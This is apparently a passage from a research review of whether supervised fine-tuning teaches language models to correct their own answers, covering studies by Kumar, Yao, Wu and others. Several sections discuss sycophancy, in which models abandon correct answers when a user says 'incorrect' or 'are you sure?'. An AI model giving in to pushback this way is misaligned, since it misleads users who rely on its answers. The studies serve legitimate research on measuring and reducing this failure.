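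The improvement from rejection sampling may have little to do with judging criticism. The share of right answers the model lost when told "incorrect" fell by about a third, but so did the share it lost when it simply tried again. It fixed no more of its wrong answers than before. Training on its own correct solutions seems to have made the model more consistent in giving answers it could already reach.

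Aneesh and colleagues argue that an ideal model would ignore these messages, because they contain no information about the reaction and are sent whether or not the answer is right. But the model has no way to detect that they are sent either way, and its first answers were wrong more often than right at every stage. Reconsidering an answer after such a message would be reasonable if it corrected enough wrong answers to make up for the right ones lost.

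When told that its wrong answers were "incorrect", the model fixed only about 6% of them, while a fresh attempt fixed about 17%. After preference training, it also changed more right answers to wrong ones than a fresh attempt would have. It ended up at roughly 32% accuracy, compared with about 41% if it had discarded its first answers and started again. The model therefore responded poorly whether or not it should have accepted the feedback.

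The setup may have made repairs harder. The chat format deletes the model's reasoning from earlier turns, so the model had its previous answer but not the reasoning behind it when the "incorrect" message prompted it to work out where that reasoning had gone wrong.

Other wordings had smaller or opposite effects. Suggesting that there "may be an issue" lowered the score by 0.3 points after the first stage and 2.1 after the last. Telling the model that its answer was correct raised the score by less than a point compared with the neutral review. Differences in wording probably also explain part of the gap between the two studies. Many of the messages in Xu and colleagues' tests were about as mild as the neutral review, and their 4B model lost about 5% of its right answers after SFT, close to what the chemistry model lost after that review.

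The chemistry results don't show whether SFT created the habit of giving in to criticism or whether the model already had it. Before SFT, Qwen3-8B predicted only 1.2% of the products correctly, so it had almost no right answers to abandon. Aneesh and colleagues trained each configuration once. They also trained a stronger 27-billion-parameter model, which reached 79.0% after the first stage alone, but they didn't test how it responds to feedback.

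### Fewer second thoughts

Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with phrases like "wait" or "let me reconsider", and SFT can change how often they do this. Before training, all of Qwen3-8B's chemistry solutions contained such a phrase. It was then trained on Kimi K3's solutions, only 11% of which contained one. After this SFT, the figure for Qwen3-8B was 13%, and it stayed close to that through the later stages.

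The student model learned Kimi K3's direct style along with the chemistry. Kimi K3 may have written that way because it could see the answer, or because the researchers asked for a concise explanation under fixed headings.

This suggests that the model may struggle with criticism because its training examples rarely show anyone noticing a mistake and recovering from it. Aneesh and colleagues hypothesize something similar. I think it's plausible, but the phrase counts give it only weak support. When told "incorrect", the model used these phrases at least eight times as often as it normally did, but this led to few repairs. The preference-trained model lost the most accuracy even though it used the phrases less often under criticism than the first-stage model did.

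Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, give a cleaner comparison of how training affects self-correction. They started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which could already solve some of their physics problems. They trained two copies on the same set of problems, one with SFT on correct solutions from a larger model and the other with RL that rewarded correct final answers. They then counted explicit reversals such as "Wait, no" in 8,000 solutions from each version, leaving out vaguer words like "hmm" and "actually".

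| | Accuracy | Reversals per solution | In right solutions | In wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.4% | 24.2 | 12.9 | 31.4 |
| After SFT | 58.4% | 14.4 | 10.4 | 19.9 |
| After RL | 54.1% | 23.9 | 20.6 | 27.7 |

The number of reversals fell after SFT in both right and wrong solutions, so the model's higher accuracy doesn't fully explain the decrease, even though right solutions contain fewer reversals. The SFT model's solutions were also longer on average, so it reversed itself only about half as often per token as before. RL left the overall number almost unchanged, but more of the reversals were in solutions that ended up right.

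The SFT model reversed itself less often and still solved more problems, so having fewer reversals isn't necessarily a loss. Woodward and colleagues never challenged the models' answers, so their results can't show whether the SFT model would take criticism worse. SFT doesn't always suppress reversals, and it can evidently produce a model that makes many of them if the training solutions contain many. The starting model was itself made by SFT on such solutions, taken from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, and it reversed itself 24 times per solution.

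### Evidence from general-purpose models

Other researchers have made the comparison missing from the chemistry study, using successive training stages of general-purpose models whose base model (the version before SFT) already gets many answers right. But the SFT data for these models covers many kinds of requests, so the results can't isolate the effect of training on correct solutions.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. After each answer they replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their correct answers. In the families where comparison was possible, every version with further training gave up more correct answers than its base model did at the same level of initial certainty. For Tülu 3, which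 starts from the Llama 3.1 base model, this tendency was strongest straight after SFT, and preference training then reduced it. For OLMo 2, it grew at each stage from SFT onwards.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) got a result that seems to point the other way. They asked three families of models mathematical and medical questions, then challenged the answers with increasingly forceful rebuttals, from simple disagreement to disagreement with citations. The base models switched from right to wrong answers at rates of 59–78%, and the versions after SFT at 51–61%. The rate for Tülu 3, which was one of the families here too, fell from 59.0% to 50.9%.

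The results probably conflict partly because the two teams used different kinds of objection. When Yao and colleagues named a wrong option in their reply instead of just expressing doubt, the Llama 3.1 base model switched to it about half the time, even on questions where it had been confident. Base models can apparently keep their answer when asked "are you sure?" and still switch when given a specific alternative. They also produce more garbled replies in conversation, which are harder to score, and the two teams handled those replies differently.

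Whether SFT looks helpful also depends on the starting point, and for SmolLM3 it does when compared with the base model. But the rate had fallen from 65.9% in the base model to 24.5% after an intermediate stage of training on selected data, and SFT then raised it to 53.4%.

Preference training doesn't have a consistent effect either, so the jump in the chemistry study may not be typical. In the tests by Yang, Zehr and colleagues, it lowered the rate for SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 and raised it by 3.3 points for OLMo 3. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) used a different measure of agreement with the user in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* and found that OLMo 3's sycophancy more than doubled during preference training. They could predict how sycophantic a trained model would be by comparing the models that wrote the preferred and rejected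 responses. That doesn't obviously explain the chemistry result, where the same model wrote both.

A low rate of changed answers can also be misleading, because it depends on both how strongly a suggestion pushes a model and how strongly the model favored its answer beforehand. Yao and colleagues separate the two. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.8 and a rival answer 0.1. A suggestion has to overcome a lead of about 2.1, the natural logarithm of the ratio between them, so a push of 3 changes the answer. If training raises the first probability to 0.98 and lowers the second to 0.01, the lead grows to about 4.6, and the same push is no longer enough. The model now looks more resistant to pressure, although the suggestion affects it just as strongly.

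In their tests, training after the base stage made the typical lead 2 to 20 times as large, while accuracy usually rose by much less. A bigger lead makes both right and wrong answers harder to change. This could explain why the chemistry model kept more of its right answers after rejection sampling but didn't fix any more of its wrong ones. RL on single answers can also make a model repeat its mistakes. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025), a model trained this way gave the same wrong answer all five times on nearly 70% of the questions it never got right.

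## What goes wrong when a model is trained on recorded corrections?

The idea that SFT can't teach revision comes largely from one set of experiments. In September 2024, Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on its own corrections and found that its second answers were barely better than its first. They concluded that SFT "on self-generated data" is insufficient for self-correction. Later papers sometimes drop that qualifier. *S²R* (2025), for example, cites the experiments as evidence that language models "typically fail to learn valid self-correction behavior through SFT", and uses SFT only to prepare a model for RL.

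The problems came from MATH, a collection of school competition problems. Kumar and colleagues kept 500 of them for testing, so each one counts for 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. The message asking the model to correct any error was the same whether its answer was right or wrong, and it contained no critique.

The researchers built two baselines from the model's own attempts, two-turn STaR and Pair-SFT. They ran three rounds of collection and training for STaR and one for Pair-SFT. Neither dataset contained a correct first answer, so they also trained a version of each with extra examples in which both answers were correct.

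| Training | First answers right | Second answers right | Corrections | Harmful changes | Share of wrong answers fixed | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
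| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns follow from the others.

Pair-SFT raised the accuracy of second answers by 12.8 points, but 12.2 of those points came from a drop in harmful changes. Corrections rose only from 23 to 27 out of 500 problems. The model mostly learned to stop replacing right answers with wrong ones, which a model can do by never changing its answers. With right-to-right examples added, Pair-SFT produced a model that made no corrections and no harmful changes, and its second answers were the most accurate in the table.

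This also affects how to read the paper's main result, that RL improved self-correction by 15.6 points. That figure compares the RL model's net gain of 4.4 points with the untrained model's loss of 11.2. By the same measure, Pair-SFT improved self-correction by 13.0 points. Because the untrained model did so much worse after the message, a method that only stopped it from changing its answers would have shown an improvement of 11.2 points.

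Pair-SFT corrected 27 wrong answers and made 18 correct answers wrong, for a net gain of 1.8 points. If each of those 45 changes had been equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least this uneven would still occur nearly a quarter of the time. So the result is compatible with a model that sometimes answers again from scratch, regardless of whether its first answer was wrong.

Plain STaR made the model change its answers more often, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Kumar and colleagues take this to mean that the model hadn't learned when to make changes. A plausible reason is that changing the answer was always correct in its training data. The same was true of the Pair-SFT data, however, and training on that data sharply reduced harmful changes, so some other difference between the two datasets must matter.

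### Training on old mistakes

Recorded corrections contain the mistakes the model was making at the time. Training changes the model, so it may later make different ones. In the jacket example, a model might learn not to add the two discounts together, but then start taking €10 off the reduced price instead of 10%. It would now need to correct an answer of €50, although it practised correcting €52. This mismatch between the mistakes in the training data and the ones the model now makes is called *distribution shift*.

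While training the Pair-SFT model, Kumar and colleagues tested how often it corrected first answers to new problems. Some of these answers came from the original model and stayed fixed throughout, while others came from the current version of the Pair-SFT model. As training went on, the share of problems it corrected rose slightly with the fixed answers but fell substantially with its own.

The researchers found a similar contrast in programming. They trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and had it repair incorrect programs written by another model, PaLM 2. Pair-SFT raised its success rate from 47.3% to 59.8%, almost as high as the 60.6% achieved with RL. They then had the model revise its own programs on a different set of tasks, HumanEval. Revision lowered the Pair-SFT model's success rate from 56.1% to 54.3%, whereas it had raised the original model's from 53.7%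 to 56.7%. HumanEval has only 164 tasks, so the 1.8-point drop is a difference of three programs. The Pair-SFT model also fixed a smaller share of its wrong programs than the original model did, about 10% compared with 17%.

These results could come from a model that learned to repair mistakes and was then tested on unfamiliar ones, but a model that ignores the first answer would produce much the same pattern. Suppose an old model and a new model each solve 55 of 100 problems, and 45 of those are the same problems. If the new model is shown the old model's 45 wrong answers and ignores them, it will still get 10 of those problems right because it can solve them on its own, which looks like a repair rate of 22%. If it is shown its own 45 wrong answers, ignores them, and solves the problems the same way as before, it will get none of them right.

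So the gap between fixing another model's mistakes and fixing its own doesn't by itself show that the model learned to repair anything. The two programming tests also use different tasks, and the repair test is closer to the training data. These complications can't fully explain the results, because the RL model was evaluated on the same two tests and gained 12.2 points when revising its own programs.

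An experiment with the RL method provides better evidence for distribution shift. When Kumar and colleagues trained it without fresh first answers from the current model, its net gain on MATH fell from 4.4 points to 0.2. The model still received RL's rewards but no longer trained on its current mistakes. A supervised method that collects its data once has the same limitation.

### Repeating the first answer

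The second failure that Kumar and colleagues describe is *collapse to no revision*, where a model asked to revise its answer gives the same one again. To measure this, they counted the edits needed to turn the first answer into the second and divided by the combined length of the two. A ratio of zero means the model repeated its answer word for word.

Before supervised fine-tuning, the model sometimes rewrote large parts of its solution. The fine-tuned models often made no edits. The model trained with Pair-SFT made somewhat more edits than the one trained with STaR and right-to-right examples, but it still edited conservatively.

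A small edit is sometimes all an answer needs. One problem in the paper asks for the remainder when a product is divided by 7. The first answer correctly reduces the product to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 but gives the remainder as 1 instead of 3, so only the last line needs to change. The small edits are worrying because Pair-SFT corrected so few answers, leaving nearly 90% of the wrong ones wrong. When the researchers let it keep revising for up to ten attempts, it didn't improve after the second.

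Collapse doesn't describe plain STaR, which switched between right and wrong answers on 125 of the 500 problems, compared with 102 for the untrained model. It better describes the results after the researchers added right-to-right examples, when the number fell to 24 for STaR and to zero for Pair-SFT. Those examples protected right answers, as intended, but also halved the share of wrong answers that STaR fixed.

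Some models may hardly revise even before this kind of training. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) tests the suspicion that the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B had too little ability to correct itself for RL to build on, by fine-tuning a copy to give second answers that differed from its first. Knowing how often a model revised before training therefore helps in judging whether training made it stop.

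### Why a model can ignore the first answer

A model might repeat its first answer because it copies that answer, or because it solves the problem again in the same way. These are hard to tell apart when the model uses *greedy decoding*, as in Kumar and colleagues' work. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so the same input always gives the same output. Even a model that makes no use of its first answer will tend to produce it again, since greedy decoding still favours the same solution.

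If a mathematics problem has one right answer, the problem alone determines what the corrected answer should be. A model that gets good enough at solving the problem can therefore fit the training examples while ignoring both the first answer and the feedback.

For Pair-SFT we can make this precise. Let $x$ be the problem, $y_1$ the first answer, $f$ the feedback and $y_2$ the target. The lowest average loss that any model can reach is the entropy $H(y_2 \mid x, y_1, f)$, which measures how uncertain the target is when everything in the input is known. A model that ignores the first answer and the feedback can reach $H(y_2 \mid x)$ at best. The cost of ignoring them is the difference:

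$$H(y_2 \mid x) - H(y_2 \mid x, y_1, f) = I(y_2;\, y_1, f \mid x)$$

The term on the right is the *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much information the first answer and the feedback add about the target once we know the problem. In Pair-SFT, the model wrote the correct attempt without seeing the incorrect one. If the researchers pair correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem at random, the incorrect attempt adds no information about the correct one. The feedback is always the same sentence, so it adds none either. The difference is therefore zero, and a perfect learner would treat a request to revise as a request to solve the problem from scratch.

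Kumar and colleagues argue that RL has a related problem. A model can do equally well on the training problems by learning to correct its first answer or by learning to give its best answer first and then not change it. Only the first strategy helps it correct mistakes on new problems. They found that ordinary two-turn RL also collapsed into the second strategy, so this shortcut isn't specific to the supervised loss.

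Real models don't learn perfectly, so the first answer can be a useful clue to the correct one. Suppose a model assigns a 40% probability to a jacket costing €52, 40% to €54 and 20% to other prices. If every first answer in the training data is wrong, a first answer of €52 rules out that price, and the probability of €54 rises to 67%. The model can therefore lower its training loss by learning to avoid the first answer, but after training this does harm whenever its first answer is right.

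Adding right-to-right examples weakens that clue. With enough of them, the clue reverses, and an unsure model does best to repeat its first answer. Neither habit involves checking whether the answer is right. This fits the STaR results well. The model trained only on wrong first answers abandoned 35% of its right first answers, while the model also trained on right first answers abandoned 4% but fixed fewer mistakes.

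The argument may also explain why plain STaR and Pair-SFT had such different effects. In STaR, the model wrote the target with its first answer in context, so the target can reuse that answer's wording. Training on these targets reinforces the model's existing way of revising, which was to change too many right answers. In Pair-SFT, the target is an ordinary solution that the model wrote from scratch. Training on it makes the second answer more like what the model would write if it hadn't been asked to revise, which under greedy decoding is usually its first answer.

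The edit distances are consistent with this explanation. STaR's edits on new problems were about the same size as those in its training data, while Pair-SFT's matched its training data less closely. Two solutions written separately will usually differ in wording, but a model that has learned to write its preferred solution will write much the same one twice. The explanation is an inference, because Kumar and colleagues didn't test whether the Pair-SFT model's second answer depended on its first.

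### The same shortcut elsewhere

Researchers also found this problem in *meta-learning*, where a model trains on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019) explains that most methods rely on tasks being "mutually exclusive", meaning that no single model can solve all of them without seeing the examples. Otherwise, the model can ignore the examples that are supposed to tell it what the task is. Kumar and colleagues cite this work as a parallel but mistakenly say that the problem arises when the tasks are mutually exclusive.

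More direct evidence comes from language models. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) studied whether fine-tuning on instructions makes models rely more on information in the input. They used passages that contradicted what the models had learned in pretraining. Llama 2 7B initially answered according to the passage about 30% of the time. This rose to 60% early in fine-tuning, then fell to around 35%, while scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. Two other model families showed the same rise and fall.

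Goyal and colleagues explain the decline with two kinds of training example. If a passage says that someone called Emmy loved playing the violin, a model has to read it to know which instrument Emmy played. If the passage is about Einstein, the model may already know the answer. Early in training, examples like Emmy's have the higher loss and push the model to use the passage. Once it has learned this, examples like Einstein's have more influence, and the model can keep lowering their loss by relying on what it already knows. Removing the training examples that had no useful passage didn't prevent the decline.

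A first answer in a correction dataset is like the passage about Einstein when the model can already solve the problem. The comparison isn't exact, because a passage states facts and a wrong answer mostly contains errors. But it suggests that a model could start using feedback early in training and stop later, and a single test at the end would miss this change.

Feedback is necessary when it changes the right answer. If the model says that the jacket costs €54 and the shopkeeper replies that both discounts apply to the original price, the right answer becomes €52. No model can work this out from the problem and its first answer alone, because the right answer depends on what the shopkeeper says. A critique can also be necessary in practice if the model can't solve the problem without it. The MATH experiments included neither kind of feedback.

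### Learning the words of a correction

A model can also get better at predicting corrections without getting better at making them. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested this with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.6 Sol found an error in each of the models' wrong solutions and wrote an instruction for repairing it. A copy of the original model, given this instruction and a worked solution, continued from the error. The researchers kept the continuations that reached the right answer and used them for SFT, without the instruction or worked solution in the input.

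They mixed this SFT in different proportions with *on-policy self-distillation*, in which a model writes its own attempts and learns to match the predictions that a copy with access to the solution makes on them. The more SFT they used, the better the model predicted corrections on questions it hadn't trained on. But when the model had to continue from an error by itself, every version with SFT did worse than self-distillation alone. Training only on corrections also lowered accuracy on five competition mathematics tests, by 7.3 points for the 4B model and 2.4 for the 8B model.

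The experiment held out only 25 questions for one model and 20 for the other, and the models already got 86–92% of them right before this training, so there was little room for improvement. The models also had to recover partway through a solution rather than respond to feedback on a finished answer. Still, the experiment shows that a falling loss on held-out corrections isn't enough to establish that SFT has worked, because a model writing its own correction has to find the right first step without the recorded text to guide it.

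### How far the 2024 result reaches

In the 2024 version of their paper, Kumar and colleagues wrote that learning skills like self-correction "might require" going beyond standard fine-tuning. They changed this to "requires" in the version published at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, although the supervised results in the main table were the same.

The supervised experiments cover two models from one family, Gemini 1.5 Flash for mathematics and Gemini 1.0 Pro for programming, both long since superseded. The paper reports results for the open model Gemma 2 2B only with the RL method. The researchers tried to give all the methods the same number of samples and training updates and didn't vary the learning rate or batch size between runs, which may have put the supervised baselines at a disadvantage.

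The training data may also have been limited. Kumar and colleagues say they collected "a large number" of two-turn attempts, but STaR could use only the successful corrections. The MATH training set has 12,000 problems, including the extra ones they moved into it. If the model corrected 4.6% of them, as it did in the test, one pass would yield about 550 examples. More passes would yield more, but mostly on problems the model was already close to solving. Since the model wrote all the data itself, the examples couldn't contain a better way to look for mistakes than the one it already had.

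Greedy decoding probably made the collapse look more complete. With random sampling, a model that answered without using its first answer would still sometimes have given a different one, making about as many corrections as harmful changes. The net gain would have stayed near zero, but the researchers would have seen a model answering the question again rather than repeating its first answer.

These experiments test whether a model can learn to find its own mistakes when asked. Their most important limit for this report is that the models never received feedback with any content, such as a critique or a failed test, so the experiments can't show whether SFT would teach a model to use it.

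The results are good evidence against these particular recipes, but they don't show that the supervised loss must fail. A supervised method with similar data has since done better. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) tested a model on revising its answers to competition mathematics problems after being told whether its first answer was right. The gain from revising rose from 1.1% to 5.0% after SFT on the model's own wrong attempts and successful revisions. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), fine-tuning on texts that contain errors and their corrections reduced models' failures to correct their own errors by 76%.

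## When does supervised training on corrections work?

Training on recorded corrections helped little in the 2024 experiments. Some later projects that used similar training reported clear gains, while others failed. The projects differ in whose errors the model sees, whether anyone tells it that its answer was wrong, which revisions the researchers keep for training, and whether the score counts all attempted corrections or only successful ones.

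### Planted errors and natural ones

The easiest way to get examples of mistakes is to insert them deliberately. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) took this idea from self-driving cars in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. A car trained only on good driving can drift towards the edge of its lane, because its training data doesn't show how to get back. One team fixed this by shifting the camera view at random during training and teaching the car to steer back.

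Wu and colleagues tried the same thing on three language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on correct step-by-step solutions. For a second copy, they planted one to four errors in a fifth of the solutions. They followed each error with the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. They masked the errors from the loss.

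The planted errors were realistic, at least for multiplication. The researchers studied the mistakes that fine-tuned models make, such as dropping a carry, and wrote a program to imitate them. They then took 100 solutions with natural errors from each model and had the program generate 10,000 errors for the same step. In 95–99% of cases, it reproduced the model's exact error at least once.

Even so, the training raised accuracy on multiplication by less than 5 points. On Sudoku, it added about 10 points for the Qwen and Llama models and nothing for Gemma. The multiplication test had limited room to show an effect for two of the models, since Qwen scored 92% and Llama only 2% when trained on clean solutions instead.

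In a second, more informative test, the researchers cut solutions off right after the first error and had the error-trained model continue. In multiplication, Qwen fixed 99% of planted errors but only 40% of natural ones. In Sudoku, it detected 94% of planted errors and 8% of natural ones. Gemma detected 83% of planted errors in multiplication and 20% of natural ones. The natural errors came from the copy trained on clean solutions, not from the tested model itself.

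Wu and colleagues blame distribution shift. But their program covered nearly all the natural errors in multiplication, so the errors themselves can't have looked very unfamiliar. I think part of the explanation is that natural errors are harder to fix than planted ones. The program plants errors at random steps, most of which the model can do correctly. Suppose a model consistently computes 7 × 8 as 54. If the program changes 6 × 4 = 24 to 25, the model can fix the error by redoing the multiplication, but it will get 54 again when it redoes 7 × 8.

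This would also explain why the models often repeated a mistake straight after admitting it. According to the paper's discussion, this almost always happened when a model noticed an error without fixing it. The figures for Qwen on multiplication suggest a lower rate, at most two fifths of such cases. Qwen noticed but failed to fix 38% of natural errors, and it repeated 15% of natural errors, which is a quarter of all its failures. Neither sampling answers more randomly nor giving the correction more weight in Qwen's training on multiplication made much difference to the correction rates.

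Sudoku was meant to be easier to check than to solve, but Qwen almost completely lost its ability to notice natural errors on Sudoku problems. The researchers measured how closely their planted errors matched natural ones only for multiplication, so unfamiliar errors may explain more of the Sudoku result.

### Why planted errors can also give a good result

*Self-Correction Bench* also tests models on planted errors, but there supervised training looks much more successful. The benchmark puts the same wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then lets the model continue. Its measure, the *self-correction blind spot*, compares how often the model reaches the right answer in the two cases:

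$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

If a model recovers from 60% of errors in the user's message but only 15% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot, the relative drop in recovery, is 75%. Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%.

Ordinary SFT data may be one reason for this. In most of the general-purpose datasets the benchmark's author examined, the typical example contained no word that might signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". After the author fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 solutions from reasoning models, where such words are common, its average blind spot fell by 76%. The table also includes a model that DeepSeek made from the same base model, using about 600,000 reasoning examples.

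| Test | Blind spot: original Llama | Blind spot: 5,306 examples | Blind spot: 600,000 examples | Own-reply errors fixed: 5,306 examples | Own-reply errors fixed: 600,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy questions | 82.9% | 8.8% | 49.0% | 61.9% | 46.2% |
| Grade-school word problems | 97.1% | 34.7% | 13.4% | 36.3% | 59.9% |
| Harder mathematics | 88.9% | 21.2% | 0.5% | 23.2% | 48.9% |

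Because the blind spot is a ratio, it would also shrink if a model got worse at fixing errors in the user's message. That can't fully explain the change on word problems, where the original model's blind spot was 97.1%. Accuracy with the error in the user's message can't exceed 100%, so the original model recovered from at most 2.9% of the errors in its own replies, compared with 36.3% after fine-tuning. Models with similar blind spots can still differ in ability. The two fine-tuned models both have an average blind spot of about 21%, but DeepSeek's fixed far more errors on the two harder tests.

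The training seems to have taught the model a general habit of reconsidering its answers. More than 98% of the 5,306 training examples had nothing to do with mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematical tests. Even without training, adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot across the 14 models by 89.3%. Many of these models could already fix the errors but didn't until they were prompted to recheck.

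In the multiplication experiment, Qwen also learned to recheck its work, and it noticed 78% of the natural errors, but rechecking helps only if the second calculation gives a different result. *Self-Correction Bench* poses an easier problem because it plants errors without regard to where the tested model would go wrong. When errors that models had made and left uncorrected were moved into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. The 76% reduction is therefore weak evidence of how well SFT teaches a model to fix the mistakes it would make on its own.

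### Trying again more often

A model can also learn to announce corrections without getting better at making them. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* by applying activation steering while models wrote. This technique adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity at every token. The patterns pushed the models towards an unrelated topic, so a model explaining probability might start describing body positions. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes stopped, said it had made a mistake and returned to the question. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B rarely did.

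One experiment tested whether SFT could teach the smaller model to recover after going off topic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote answers that wander off topic, admit it and start again. In one, an explanation of how to add fractions turns into a history of Roman aqueducts before returning to fractions. The smaller model was trained only on the part of each of these answers from the admission onwards. They made up between 10% and 90% of the examples in nine versions of the dataset, and the rest were ordinary answers.

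The model started again more often when it was trained on more of these examples, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same. "Improved" means only that another AI model scored the last attempt higher than the first on how well it kept to the question.

Whether this counts as success depends on whether we measure how many answers the model recovers or how often its restarts help. Suppose a model restarts in 2 of 100 answers and half of the restarts help. If training raises the number of restarts to 20 and half still help, successful recoveries go from 1 to 10. The model recovers more often, but each restart is no more likely to help. A simple instruction had much the same effect on Llama 3.3 70B. When told to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, the model restarted in 31.7% of answers instead of 7.4%, and about half of the restarts helped in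 both cases.

The steering continued during the second attempt, which may have limited what any training could achieve. When the researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B its own off-topic text with the steering switched off, about 95% of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering. McKenzie and colleagues also note that they tried only one training recipe and never trained the model while steering it. Their experiment is good evidence that more attempts at correction don't necessarily produce more successes, but weak evidence about what SFT can teach in ordinary conditions.

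### Telling the model whether it was right

The strongest of these supervised results on a model's own mistakes comes from *Self-Distillation Zero*. Its first stage, self-revision training, is an ordinary supervised method with an unusual dataset. The researchers ran it separately for mathematics and programming:

1. The model answers 10,000 questions, once each. About half of the answers are right.
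2. A program checks each answer.
3. The researchers add a sentence that depends on the result and have the model continue. After a wrong answer, the sentence is "Wait, this response is not correct, let me start over." After a right one, it is "Let me rephrase the above solution." The model writes three revisions of each answer.
4. The researchers keep revisions that end in a right answer, which leaves 6,000 examples.
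5. They fine-tune the model on those examples with two losses.

Write $x$ for the question, $y_1$ for the first answer, $v$ for the sentence with the verdict and $y_2$ for the revision. For each example, the two losses add up to

$$L = -\log p_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1, v) \;-\; \log p_\theta(y_1, v, y_2 \mid x)$$

The first term trains the model to revise when it can see its answer and the verdict. The second trains it to write the whole sequence, including the verdict, from the question alone. The model is therefore also trained to write wrong first answers, which Wu and colleagues deliberately masked. The aim is for the model to learn to judge and correct its answers as it writes.

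After self-revision training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 57.6% on eight mathematics and programming tests, up from 49.8%. Supervised fine-tuning on solutions by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 reached 50.0%, and rejection-sampling fine-tuning reached 54.3%. These baselines had no obvious disadvantage in data or settings. They drew on 15,000 questions, and rejection sampling used 60,000 answers, compared with 40,000 for self-revision training. All three methods used the same learning rate.

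Self-revision training increased the average answer length on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 3,700 to about 8,500 tokens, so some of the gain may come from longer answers. A second stage cut the length to 3,500 tokens and raised the average score to 60.3%, but it used on-policy self-distillation instead of supervised fine-tuning.

All those scores are for single answers without feedback. The researchers tested revision separately on the AIME, using the same kind of verdict sentence as in training. They also tried each loss alone:

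| Training | Average on eight tests | AIME, first answer | AIME, second answer | Net gain from revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 59.6% | 60.7% | 1.1 points |
| First loss only (revise after a verdict) | 52.2% | 62.1% | 66.7% | 4.6 points |
| Second loss only (write the whole sequence) | 56.4% | 65.4% | 67.9% | 2.5 points |
| Both losses | 57.6% | 66.7% | 71.7% | 5.0 points |

Most of the improvement in single answers came with the second loss, while the first loss did more for revision.

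The revision test evidently reuses the same 30 problems many times. The paper describes it as covering 1,000 AIME questions, but the 2024 exam had only 30, and the first-answer scores for the untrained and fully trained models match those in the main results, which average eight attempts at each problem. Repeated attempts reduce the effect of luck on each problem, but they don't show whether the gain would hold on other problems. A gain of 5 points is equivalent to solving one and a half more of the 30 problems. The revision results also leave out the models trained with rejection sampling and with SFT on expert solutions, so we can't tell whether those methods would have improved revision too.

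The verdict also makes the task easier, because the model only has to find a better answer, not work out whether its first one was wrong. The researchers argue that the model learned to use the verdict to correct its answer instead of just sampling a new one, but their other results make that hard to establish. Given eight attempts at each of the 30 problems, the trained model solved 26 at least once. If these are the same attempts that averaged 66.7%, then 80 of the 240 were wrong, and 32 of those were on problems that the model never solved. Depending on how the other 48 were spread across problems, a fresh attempt would fix between about 10% and 52% of the wrong answers, a range that includes the net 15% that revision fixed.

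By the same calculation, a fresh attempt by the untrained model would fix at least 7%, but its revisions fixed a net 2.7%. Apparently, either seeing its wrong answer made the model less likely to find the right one, or it changed some right answers to wrong ones. Training may therefore have helped mainly by teaching the model to abandon a wrong answer, which is useful even if the model doesn't find the mistake.

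### Revising without a verdict

In *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models*, Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina (2025) used a similar method but never told the model whether its first answer was right. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini on 500 factual questions and tested them on another 500. In each round of training, a model answered the questions and revised its answers, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on the successful revisions.

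They compared two sources of first answers. In one version, these always came from the original model. In the other, the model that had trained on corrections also wrote the first answers. The table gives the best scores for selected variants:

| Model | Who writes the first answers | First answers right | Second answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Original model | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Trained model | 24.4% | 23.2% |
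| Phi-3-mini | Original model | 29.4% | 37.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | Trained model, restarting from the original each round | 35.2% | 38.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | Trained model, building on the previous round | 39.2% | 39.4% |

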